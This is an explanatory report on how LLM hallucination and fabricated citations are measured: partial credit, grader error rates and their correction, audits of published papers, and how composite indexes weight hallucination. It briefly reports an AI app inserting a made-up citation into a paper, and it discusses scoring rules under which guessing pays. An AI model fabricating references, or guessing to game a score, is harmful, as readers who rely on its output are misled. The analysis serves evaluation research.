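The second list scores higher under the first rule because all its works exist. It scores lower when only sound references count, and slightly higher when partly wrong ones get half credit. The first list scores much higher under the last rule, because that rule gives nearly full credit to a reference with a wrong detail and almost none to one that doesn't support the claim.

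Those weights suit a reader who wants evidence for each claim. A journal editor might worry more about fabricated references, which can force a retraction or correction. If the editor keeps half credit but deducts a point for each fabricated reference, the first list scores 4 and the second 6.5. If a list must be free of errors to earn any credit, both models score zero, since each list contains at least one error.

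### Should partly right work earn credit?

The main argument for partial credit is that some errors are more serious than others. A missing issue number wastes a few seconds at most, while a fabricated reference can waste an afternoon. If both count as failures, the score doesn't change when a model replaces serious errors with minor ones. For example, if the first model above corrected the author names and titles in its flawed references but still got the page numbers wrong, its score for sound references would stay at 4.

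Partial credit also helps developers find the cause of an error. In the BibTeX study, a single-stage tool that let models look up references in a database as they wrote corrected about half of the missing fields but only 15 percent of the fields copied from another work. An all-or-nothing score would not have shown this difference.

Partial credit is hardest to justify when a small error changes the conclusion, as with the Mastercard footnote. An answer to an insurance question can identify the driver at fault and quote the policy accurately, but still be useless if it misses the exclusion that denies coverage. Averaging over criteria can give such an answer a high score. These errors may also be harder to catch than obvious ones because everything around them is right.

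Partial credit also gives graders more to disagree about. In the BibTeX study, when a reference had the DOI of a preprint instead of the published version, the judging model labeled the DOI "substituted" and the human annotator labeled it "partially correct". These cases accounted for all 29 of their disagreements in a sample of 76 DOIs. The disagreements didn't affect the study's accuracy figures because neither label earned credit, but they would have if partially correct answers had earned half a point.

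Whether strict scoring or partial credit is better depends on how the output will be used. If the criteria cover only things that matter, strict scoring suits work that nobody will check, because one decisive error can make the rest unusable. Partial credit is more informative for drafts that an expert will revise. If testers publish the number of references or answers in each category as well as a score, readers can apply the rule that fits their own use.

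## Errors made by graders and citation checkers

All the rates described so far depend on graders, who miss some real errors and report others that aren't there. A few false alarms hardly matter when half of a model's references are fabricated, but they can outnumber the real fabrications when those are as rare as they are in published papers.

Three numbers describe how well a grader or citation checker performs:

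- Sensitivity (se) is the share of real errors that it reports.
- Specificity (sp) is the share of sound items that it passes. The remainder, 1 − sp, is its false-alarm rate.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are real errors.

### Validating a grader against people

Testers measure a grader's errors by having people label a sample of outputs, running the grader on the same sample and comparing the verdicts. Many studies publish only the overall agreement, such as the 95.56 percent that Bang and colleagues reported for short answers. Overall agreement can make a grader look better than it is when few answers are wrong. If 5 in 100 answers are wrong, a program that marks every answer correct agrees with people 95 percent of the time but finds none of the errors.

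In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked language models for his own biography and marked the errors himself, so he didn't need a database of facts. The abstract gives the number of models as 29, but the full results list 33. He then tested five models as graders. He gave each one the biographies and a list of false statements he had found in them, such as a wrong year for his doctorate or an interest in photography, and asked it to identify which of these each biography contained.

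The counts in the table are whole numbers that fit the published precision and sensitivity, assuming GPT-4o-mini was tested on the same 100 errors as Gemini 2.0 Flash. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

| Grader | Known errors | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 77 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88 | 81 | 32 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 77 | 42 | 0.74 |
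| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 57 | 36 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 34 | 100 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 found equally many errors, but GPT-5.2 raised 42 false alarms and Gemini only one. A higher F1 doesn't guarantee a more accurate total, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported 93 errors where there were 100, because its false alarms nearly made up for the errors it missed. GPT-5.2 has a better F1 but reported 119 errors where there were 88. (The different totals suggest that the two older graders checked a slightly different set of biographies.)

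Even the score of 0.93 is weak evidence of how well a grader would find errors by itself. The graders only had to match each text against a list of falsehoods, and Monperrus notes that this method can't detect a falsehood that isn't on the list. The test also covers only one man's life.

### How citation checkers perform

Shi and colleagues tested their own checker, CiteAudit, against language models and GPTZero's commercial tool on two sets of references. For the first, they altered real references to produce 2,500 fakes and mixed them with 3,586 real ones. The second came from actual manuscripts and contained 467 faulty references and 2,889 sound ones. They counted real works cited with wrong details as fake, and they checked the labels by hand.

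| Checker | Fakes found, altered set | Real references flagged, altered set | Fakes found, manuscripts | Real references flagged, manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

GPTZero found a consistent share of the fakes across the two sets, which Shi and colleagues tested statistically. They describe the results on the two sets as consistent, but the false alarms were not. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set and 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose models did not reliably search the web even when told to, which may explain some of the variation.

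Overall accuracy is again a poor measure of how well a checker works. About 86 percent of the references from manuscripts were sound, so a checker that accepted every reference would have been about 86 percent accurate. Of the eight checkers in the study, only CiteAudit did better, at 95 percent. Its lead is large, but its developers also built the test and supplied the labels.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well a program that only looks up DOIs and twelve language models without search tools could detect hallucinated references. Most of the references were to machine-learning papers. The DOI program had the lowest false-alarm rate, wrongly flagging 4 percent of the real references, but it found only 22 percent of the hallucinated ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest false-alarm rate, at 70 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 92 percent of the hallucinated references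 and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the real ones.

When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it found 97 percent of the hallucinated references instead of 84 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 48 percent of the real ones, up from 41 percent. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database is missing some real references. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran a rule-based program first and passed only the uncertain cases to a language model, the combination found 99 percent of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the real ones. They call this performance an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

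A grader's error rates can also change with the papers tested, the date and the prompt. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41 to 76 percent on a separate set with papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were probably too recent to be in its training data. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7 percent of real references in May 2026 and 15 percent in September, on the same test and under the same model name. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but left the ranking of models almost unchanged. A study that takes its grader's error rates from an earlier paper may therefore be using the wrong rates.

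The results here also depend on how a hallucination is defined. If flagging a real work cited with wrong details counts as a false accusation, the rule-based program does better alone than combined with a language model.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger calculate that if 2 percent of references are hallucinated, the best checkers raise 6 to 10 flags for each real hallucination, and the worst raise more than 35. They report that the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated checker in 2026 and found a significant false-alarm rate. People have to review every flag before anyone accuses an author.

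### Wrong reference answers

A grader that compares answers with a reference will mark a right answer wrong if the reference is wrong. Haas and colleagues dealt with this problem when they turned SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified. After removing similar questions and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They compared the reference answers with the original sources and with answers from models that could search the web, corrected some of them, and discarded 145 whose sources conflicted or allowed more than one answer.

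That is 12 percent of the questions, four times the 3 percent that Wei and colleagues estimated to be faulty in the original test. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, Haas and colleagues preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. Models are especially likely to be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong, so this selection probably raised the share of faulty questions. Also, a reference answer can be right even when sources conflict.

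Discarding the 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 56.5. Haas and colleagues then replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, the reference answer is 33.7738, but anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. The ranges raised the score to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The final score of 55.6 is lower because the team then removed 73 of the easier questions.

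Faulty reference answers matter most for the best models. If 3 percent of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will appear to get 3 percent wrong. A developer who tries to eliminate those last errors will be training the model to repeat the test's mistakes. The same fault makes little difference to the score of a model that gets 60 percent wrong.

Some answers are hard to grade even with a sound reference. To find them, Haas and colleagues graded each answer ten times with settings that made the grader's output more random, then read the answers on which its verdicts differed most. In one case, the reference answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. When asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department,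 the model replied that the series gives no exact number, which could count as a wrong answer or an abstention. The grader also had trouble with correct answers that included extra information.

### Correcting an observed rate

A tester who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true error rate from the observed one. Let r be the true share of wrong outputs and q the share that the grader reports as wrong. The grader catches a share se of the wrong outputs and raises a false alarm on a share 1 − sp of the sound ones, so

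q = se × r + (1 − sp) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

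CiteAudit's sensitivity and specificity on references from manuscripts were both about 95 percent. If it flags 40 percent of a chatbot's references, the corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.90, or about 39 percent. The correction is small because the missed fabrications nearly cancel out the false alarms.

Now suppose the checker flags 5.2 percent of the references in a set of published papers. The corrected rate is 0.002 / 0.90, or about 0.2 percent, so nearly all the flags are false alarms. The table shows what happens if the specificity differs slightly from 95 percent.

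| Specificity | Corrected rate if the checker flags 40% | Corrected rate if the checker flags 5.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 38.2% | −0.9% |
| 95% | 38.9% | 0.2% |
| 96% | 39.6% | 1.3% |

A 1-point mistake in the specificity changes the result for the common error by less than 1 point, but it makes the rate for the rare error either negative, which is impossible, or nearly six times as high. Even with the 2,889 real references that Shi and colleagues used, the specificity is uncertain by about 0.8 points because of chance alone.

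A corrected rate therefore needs a margin of error. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the human-labelled sample. They calculate that narrowing the estimate to a 10-point range can take about 200 labelled answers for a grader that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones. The margin grows as the grader gets worse, roughly doubling if sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 falls by half. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against using the correction indiscriminately.

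Lee and colleagues also recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then adding more examples of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. When errors are rare, sound outputs contribute most, because the result depends almost entirely on the specificity. The number needed can be very large. If a checker raised no false alarms on 30,000 real references, we could conclude only that its false-alarm rate was probably below 0.01 percent.

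The correction also fails if the sensitivity and specificity were measured on material where the grader performs differently. In Shi and colleagues' manuscript set, 14 percent of the references were faulty, but GPT-5.2 flagged 52 percent. On the altered references, it had a sensitivity of 91 percent and a specificity of 100 percent, and correcting with those figures raises the estimate to 57 percent.

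### Graders from the model's own family

A grader model may be too lenient when it scores models from the same company. Models trained on similar data could make the same factual errors, so the grader might mark another model's error as correct. A reference answer limits this problem because the grader only has to compare the model's answer with it, but scores can still be biased when the model's answer is hedged or incomplete.

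A grader's bias towards models from its own company is hard to see in most validation results. Monperrus doesn't report the graders' mistakes separately for each company's models, so his figures can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was more lenient towards biographies by other Gemini models. The November 2026 results of AA-Omniscience provide some indirect evidence. An OpenAI model graded the answers, yet models from Google and Anthropic took the top three places. Favouritism towards OpenAI cannot explain their lead, but it could still have raised OpenAI's models within the rest of the ranking.

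If a grader favours one model family, correcting every model's score with the same sensitivity and specificity won't remove the bias. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of answers wrong. The grader catches 90 percent of the first model's errors but only 75 percent of the errors from the second, which belongs to the grader's own family. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of each model's correct answers. The observed error rates are 19.6 and 16.6 percent. Correcting both with the average sensitivity gives 21.9 and 18.1 percent, so the false gap between the models widens from 3.0 to 3.7 points.

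*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore distinguishes shared calibration from model-specific calibration. In the example, using each model's own sensitivity would give 20 percent for both models. The drawback is that people have to label a separate sample for every model in the ranking.

### The Topaz audit

Audits of published papers look for errors far rarer than those in most model tests. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published one in *The Lancet*. Their program scanned about 2.5 million papers, published between January 2023 and February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the program flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, or about 1 in 24,000.

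A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent would have produced about 9,700 false flags, more than twice the total number the program reported. The program's specificity must therefore have been above 99.99 percent. To achieve this, it first looked up each reference's PubMed identifier and compared the record with the title and other details given in the paper. If they didn't match, it applied further filters and then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a reference as fabricated only if all four searches failed, and as an ordinary error if it found the work under another identifier. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles.

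CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91 percent, which implies about 360 false alarms among the 4,046 flags, or about one for every 270,000 references checked. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the validation did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. The true number of fabricated references would be about 7,400 if the system caught half of those it checked, and about 37,000 if it caught a tenth.

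The trend is more reliable than the total, provided the system missed a similar share of fabricated references each year. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate stayed at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 in early 2026. False alarms probably make this rise look smaller than it was. If they were spread evenly over the papers, they would account for about 1.5 references per 10,000 papers, and subtracting them would change a 14-fold increase into a 22-fold one.

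### The Zhao audit and its baseline

In an audit that also appeared in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues put the number of hallucinated references added to four archives in 2025 alone at an estimated 146,932, which is 36 times as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

A minor part of the gap arises because Zhao and colleagues included the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN as well as PubMed Central. PubMed Central alone accounts for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 hallucinated references they estimated for August 2025. Their data ended that month, and they assumed that the trends would continue to the end of the year. They put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27 percent of references, about 20 times the rate of about 0.013 percent calculated from the Topaz figures for late 2025.

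The main reason is probably the choice of references to check. HealthDay (2026) reports that the Topaz audit excluded the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if an author or a program had given it a wrong one. The team therefore probably excluded most fabricated references. The four-database rule then removed any doubtful cases.

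Zhao and colleagues checked references whether or not they had an identifier. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1 percent. A language model then removed references to websites and other non-academic sources and helped repair titles that software had extracted badly, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

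Many of the references that Zhao and colleagues still could not match were real. The team measured how the unmatched share changed over time, without trying to decide which references were real. The share was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, then rose sharply. The early level reflects obscure works, misprints, extraction errors and references that people invented without a chatbot. The team attributes only the excess over that level to language models.

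In terms of the correction formula, the early level, b, serves as the false-alarm rate, 1 − sp. The corrected rate becomes

r = (q − b) / (se − b)

Suppose that 1.0 percent of references were unmatched before chatbots and 1.3 percent are now. In a million references, 10,000 would have been unmatched anyway and 3,000 are new. These figures don't show which references are the new ones, but estimating their number doesn't require a near-perfect checker. The baseline also comes from millions of references instead of a small hand-labelled sample.

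Zhao and colleagues report the excess, q − b, which is lower than r if the search misses some hallucinations. It probably misses some, because they accept a title as real if several papers cite it on Google Scholar, even if nobody can find the work. This supports their claim that the estimate is conservative.

The method's main weakness is that the rate of ordinary matching failures may have changed. If databases had become slower to add new papers and this rate had risen from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, a third of the excess in the example would be spurious. However, the increase in unmatched references appeared in all four archives, even though the team extracted their references in different ways. On arXiv, the increase was larger in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more such signs. Slower databases would not easily explain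 that pattern.

The Topaz method provides a list of individual references, which an editor needs to correct the record. The baseline method is better for estimating how many references are fabricated.

### Models, authors and editors

Neither audit measures how often a language model fabricates citations. A fabricated reference reaches a published paper only if a model invents it, an author keeps it and an editor lets it through. Suppose authors take 10 percent of their references from a model, the model fabricates 10 percent of those, the authors miss 30 percent of the fabrications and journals publish 85 percent of what is left. The published rate is then 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26 percent. If a new model fabricates half as often but authors take twice as many of their references from it, the published rate doesn't change.

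CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that an AI app Topaz was using to polish a paper inserted a made-up citation. He missed it, and so did peer reviewers over several rounds, before an editor caught it. His audit would not have counted that fabrication, because it was never published.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which isn't designed to check references. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with the published journal versions and found that 85.3 percent of those references remained. Journals may do somewhat better than this suggests, because some of the unmatched references were real and didn't need to be removed. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references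 in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had not corrected or otherwise responded to 98.4 percent of the affected papers in the Topaz audit.

Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of false references in papers by single authors and small teams than in papers by large teams. Small teams may use language models more or have fewer people to notice a false reference, but the audit can't distinguish between these explanations. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have contributed to the increase that Topaz and colleagues found.

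The rise in published fabrications since 2024 is therefore compatible with models that fabricate less often than before.

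## How hallucination measures are weighted in composite scores

A composite score combines several measures into one number. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, for example, ranks language models by one score covering office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The formula determines how much a high hallucination rate lowers a model's score. Readers who see only that score can't tell how often the model makes things up.

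A publisher can treat hallucinations in four ways:

- A weighted average multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results, so strong results elsewhere can make up for a high hallucination rate.
- A net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones.
- A gate sets a task's score to zero if the output contains a given fault, whatever else it gets right.
- Separate reporting lists the hallucination measure beside the others without combining them.

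### The weights in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis added its AA-Omniscience test to the index in January 2026, with version 4.0. VentureBeat reported at the time that accuracy and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25 percent. The index uses the non-hallucination rate, which is 100 percent minus the hallucination rate, so higher is better. The weights have changed twice since, according to Artificial Analysis's published version history.

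| Version | Introduced | Accuracy | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |

Version 4.1 gave more weight to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. As part of that change, the weight on hallucination fell by more than a third, while the weight on accuracy rose.

Eight other tests make up the remaining 85 percent of version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026. The three largest, at 15 percent each, are AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks; FrontierCode 2.0, which requires changes to real software; and Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific computing tasks.

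### Two models under three sets of weights

The November results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon show how much the weights matter. Fable had an accuracy of 68 percent and a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. Carbon's figures were about 59 and 11 percent. In version 5.0.1, AA-Omniscience contributes 0.10 × 68 + 0.05 × (100 − 69), or about 8.4 points, to Fable's index. The table repeats the calculation for both models with other weights.

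| Weights | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% accuracy, 6.25% non-hallucination (version 4.0) | 6.2 | 9.2 | Carbon by 3.0 |
| 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination (version 5.0.1) | 8.4 | 10.3 | Carbon by 1.9 |
| 15% accuracy only | 10.2 | 8.8 | Fable by 1.4 |

Carbon leads under both sets of published weights. Fable leads if only accuracy counts, or if accuracy has at least about six times the weight of the non-hallucination rate.

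A measure's influence on a ranking depends on both its weight and how far apart the models score on it. Accuracy has twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate in version 5.0.1, but Fable leads Carbon by only 9 points on accuracy, while Carbon leads by 58 on the non-hallucination rate. In the composite score, accuracy therefore gives Fable an advantage of 0.9 points, and the non-hallucination rate gives Carbon an advantage of 2.9.

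Carbon would have a higher total than Fable under any of these weights. A comparison table from Google DeepMind gives Carbon 59 points on version 5.0 of the index and Fable 49. Putting the whole 15 percent on accuracy would only reduce Carbon's lead from 10 points to between 6 and 7, because most of the lead comes from other tests.

### When one more guess raises the index

The weights also determine when a guess is better for the index than an abstention. Under the net score, a guess raises the expected score if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The index has no single threshold, because the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by the number of responses that were not correct, which differs from model to model.

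Let r be the accuracy weight divided by the non-hallucination weight. A model has accuracy c and hallucination rate H on N questions. Suppose it answers one question on which it would otherwise have abstained, and its answer has probability q of being right.

- If the answer is right, accuracy rises by 1/N. The hallucination rate also rises, by about H / (N(1 − c)), because the number of wrong answers stays the same while the number of responses that were not correct falls by one.
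- If the answer is wrong, accuracy stays the same and the hallucination rate rises by 1 / (N(1 − c)).

Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, the extra answer raises the index on average if

q × (r(1 − c) − H) > 1 − q

which gives

q > 1 / (r(1 − c) + 1 − H)

This threshold is arithmetic from the published weights, not a rule that Artificial Analysis states. The table applies it to the two models.

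| Scoring | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0% | 0% |
| Net score | 50% | 50% |
| Index 5.0.1 (r = 2) | About 105% | 58% |
| Index 4.0 (r = 1) | About 158% | 77% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that even an extra answer certain to be right would not help. For Fable under version 5.0.1, one more right answer per 100 questions adds 0.10 points through accuracy and subtracts about 0.11 through the hallucination rate. Because the published results are rounded, Fable's true threshold could be anywhere from about 100 to 111 percent. Replacing an abstention with a right answer would hardly change its index.

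The equal weights in version 4.0 could lower the index of a model that had improved. In the earlier example, a model has 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. If it learns 30 of the answers it lacked, its net score rises from 20 to 50, but its contribution to the index under version 4.0 falls from 6.7 to 6.5 points. Version 5.0.1 fixed this case by doubling the relative weight of accuracy, so the contribution rises from 7.3 to 8.7 points.

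Version 5.0.1 penalizes guessing less than the net score does for models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate. A model with 20 percent accuracy and a 40 percent hallucination rate gains from any answer that is more than 45 percent likely to be right. This threshold can fall as low as 33 percent, for a model that has abstained on everything so far. Under version 4.0, it could never fall below 50 percent.

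Asking more caution of models that know more makes some sense, since people may be less inclined to check their answers. But it would be odd to design a rule under which a model gains nothing from a right answer, and the effect probably comes from the choice of denominator. If the index subtracted wrong answers as a share of all questions, every model would have the same threshold. That threshold would be 5/15, or 33 percent, with weights of 10 and 5, and 50 percent with equal weights, as under the net score.

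These incentives apply to developers more than to the models during the test, because the AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't mention the index or its weights.

### Where the index and the net score disagree

The net score and the index use the same answers but can rank models differently. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 10 for Claude Opus 4.5. The Gemini model had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, and the Claude model had 43 and 58 percent. (VentureBeat doesn't match the figures for Google's two models to their names, but only this pair gives a net score of 13.)

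| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 13 | 10 |
| Contribution to index 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Contribution with the 5.0.1 weights | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Contribution with 15% on accuracy only | 8.1 | 6.5 |

The Gemini model ranks first by net score and by accuracy, and the Claude model ranks first under both sets of index weights. Both rankings are valid, but they differ because one wrong answer cancels one right answer in the net score, whereas the index gives more credit for abstaining on questions the model can't answer.

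The net score and the index also differ on the update from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. On the older AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent and the hallucination rate from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Per 100 questions, that is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score is unchanged. With accuracy weighted at 10 percent and hallucination at 5 percent, these changes would lower the model's index score by about 0.3 points. Only a developer who followed the index would see a reason to undo the update, and it would be a small one.

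### A gate for legal work

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark built by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In each task, an AI agent without internet access reads a set of case documents and writes something a lawyer might need, such as a memo or a deposition summary.

Three language models from different companies then grade the work against a list of criteria. The lists have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. A separate check looks for hallucinations in two steps:

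1. One judge lists statements that may be false and quotes the evidence.
2. A second judge, instructed to be sceptical, compares each flag with the case documents. It upholds, dismisses or merges the flags and decides whether each remaining hallucination is material or minor.

One material hallucination sets a task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis reports minor hallucinations but doesn't deduct points for them. If a task has no material hallucinations, its score is the share of the three graders who found every criterion met, so it scores 2/3 if two of them did. The headline figure is the average over all tasks.

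Artificial Analysis introduced the gate after Harvey had human experts compare pairs of responses. When both responses were otherwise thorough, hallucinations were a primary factor in which one the experts preferred. That is a good reason to weight hallucinations heavily, but it doesn't show that a response containing one is worthless, because an expert can prefer the response without hallucinations and still find the other useful after correcting it.

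The gate lowers the score only on tasks that would otherwise have scored above zero. Suppose a model meets each of 55 criteria 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all of them on about 33 percent of tasks. If a quarter of its work contained a material hallucination, and hallucinations were equally common in work that met every criterion and work that didn't, the gate would lower its score from 33 to 25 percent. If all the hallucinations were in work that failed a criterion, the score would stay at 33 percent.

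Combining the gate with all-or-nothing grading also means that an agent loses nothing by guessing a detail that a criterion requires and it can't find. Suppose a memo must state the notice period in a contract. An agent that leaves the period out fails a criterion and scores zero, and one that makes up a period also scores zero unless the guess happens to be right. A made-up detail that no criterion asks for can only lower the score. The agent doesn't see the criteria, so it can't be sure which case applies.

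A secondary measure, the near-pass rate, handles this case better because it allows one or two missed criteria but still applies the gate. An otherwise complete memo that omits the notice period would pass, while one that invents a wrong period would score zero if the checker judged the error material. The near-pass rate is therefore useful alongside the headline figure for assessing whether an agent admits gaps.

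Gates make false alarms more damaging. If each memo contains 100 statements and the checker wrongly flags one in every 1,000 sound statements, about 10 percent of memos without hallucinations will score zero. The second judge reduces this risk, and Artificial Analysis says the check errs towards a conservative scope, which probably means it misses some real hallucinations. Artificial Analysis chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for the check after comparing alternatives. A weakness in that model could affect scores more than a weakness in one member of the grading panel, because a single upheld flag reduces a task's score to zero.

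Artificial Analysis also reports the average number of hallucinations per task, which distinguishes a memo with one material error from one with ten. The average excludes tasks the agent abandoned or failed to finish, so an agent that gives up on the hardest tasks could have a low average even though it would score zero on those tasks in the headline figure.

### Gates for other faults

Harvey LAB-AA is not part of the Intelligence Index, so its hallucination gate doesn't affect a model's total. Two tests in the index have gates for faults other than hallucination. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out work across simulated business software. An agent scores zero on a task if it breaks any guardrail, meaning a condition that held at the start and had to remain true. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. In FrontierCode 2.0, a code change scores zero if it fails any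 check the benchmark's designers consider essential.

These gates suit faults that a program can test for or that would stop people from using the work. A company could not accept an automated workflow that completed nine tasks but deleted its customer records, yet averaging would give that workflow a high score. Whether a hallucination is that serious depends on what it is about, so a hallucination gate needs a severity rating, and mistakes in the rating can make the gate wrong too.

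A gate can instead penalize omissions more than inventions. ITBench-AA asks agents to find the root causes of faults in computer systems. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are real. For an incident with two causes, an agent that lists both and two false ones scores 50 percent, while an agent that lists only one true cause scores zero. Although this would be a poor rule for a legal memo, it makes sense here if engineers can rule out a false lead quickly but might never find a cause that the agent missed.

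### Whether these scores count fabricated citations

The Intelligence Index doesn't measure fabricated citations. AA-Omniscience consists of questions with short factual answers. An invented court case would count as a wrong answer to a question about the name of a case, but the test doesn't cover references attached to longer answers.

AA-Briefcase comes closer because its agents write reports that may cite the files they received. However, its graders are instructed to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". They see only the submitted work, not the cited files, and are told not to fail an item just because they can't check a source. This protects real citations, but a made-up reference in the right format could also pass. AA-Briefcase has three times the weight of the non-hallucination rate in the index.

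Harvey LAB-AA has a hallucination gate that checks whether an agent has attributed something to the case documents that isn't in them. The gate excludes citations to case law, statutes and legal doctrine, so an invented precedent lowers the score only if it causes the work to fail one of the criteria. A law firm that chose a model by this score alone would still need to test for invented precedents.

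The exclusion is practical because checking an answer against a closed set of documents is much easier than checking it against all of American law, and a gate with many false alarms would make the score useless. A separate test could look up each cited case in a legal database and report the fabricated-citation rate beside the gated score.

### Composites of behaviour

Some composites score how a model behaves towards the user instead of how many problems it solves. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with a list of criteria written by physicians. A language model checks the reply against each criterion. Meeting a desirable criterion adds points, and meeting an undesirable one subtracts them. The score for a conversation is

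(points earned − points lost) / total positive points

Suppose the positive criteria are worth 20 points and a reply earns 16 of them, scoring 80 percent. If it also lost 5 points under a criterion that penalised a false statement, it would score 11/20, or 55 percent.

The headline score then falls by 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters a reply runs over 2,000 and rises by the same amount for every 500 under. At 3,000 characters, the reply in the example would drop from 55 to about 49 percent. This length adjustment discourages padding replies with statements that might meet criteria. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians, uses a smaller adjustment of 1.47 points. Artificial Analysis averages the results over all conversations, limits the average to between 0 and 100 percent, and also publishes the score without the length adjustment.

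HealthBench has no fixed weight for hallucination. How much a false statement lowers the score depends on whether a physician wrote a criterion that covers it and how many points that criterion carries. A fabricated citation could therefore lower the score a lot in one conversation and not at all in another. Physicians can match the penalty to the medical risk, but an error they didn't anticipate may not lower the score.

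AA-PersonalityBench measures communication style. Its graders judge models on 30 traits, which Artificial Analysis combines into eight indexes, alongside 21 measured characteristics that it reports as well. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of results for that model, explains how it calculates the indexes:

1. Each model gets an Elo rating for each trait. Elo ratings, originally from chess, express how often one competitor beats another.
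2. Each rating becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average model.
3. The index averages the z-scores of its traits, so each trait has the same weight.
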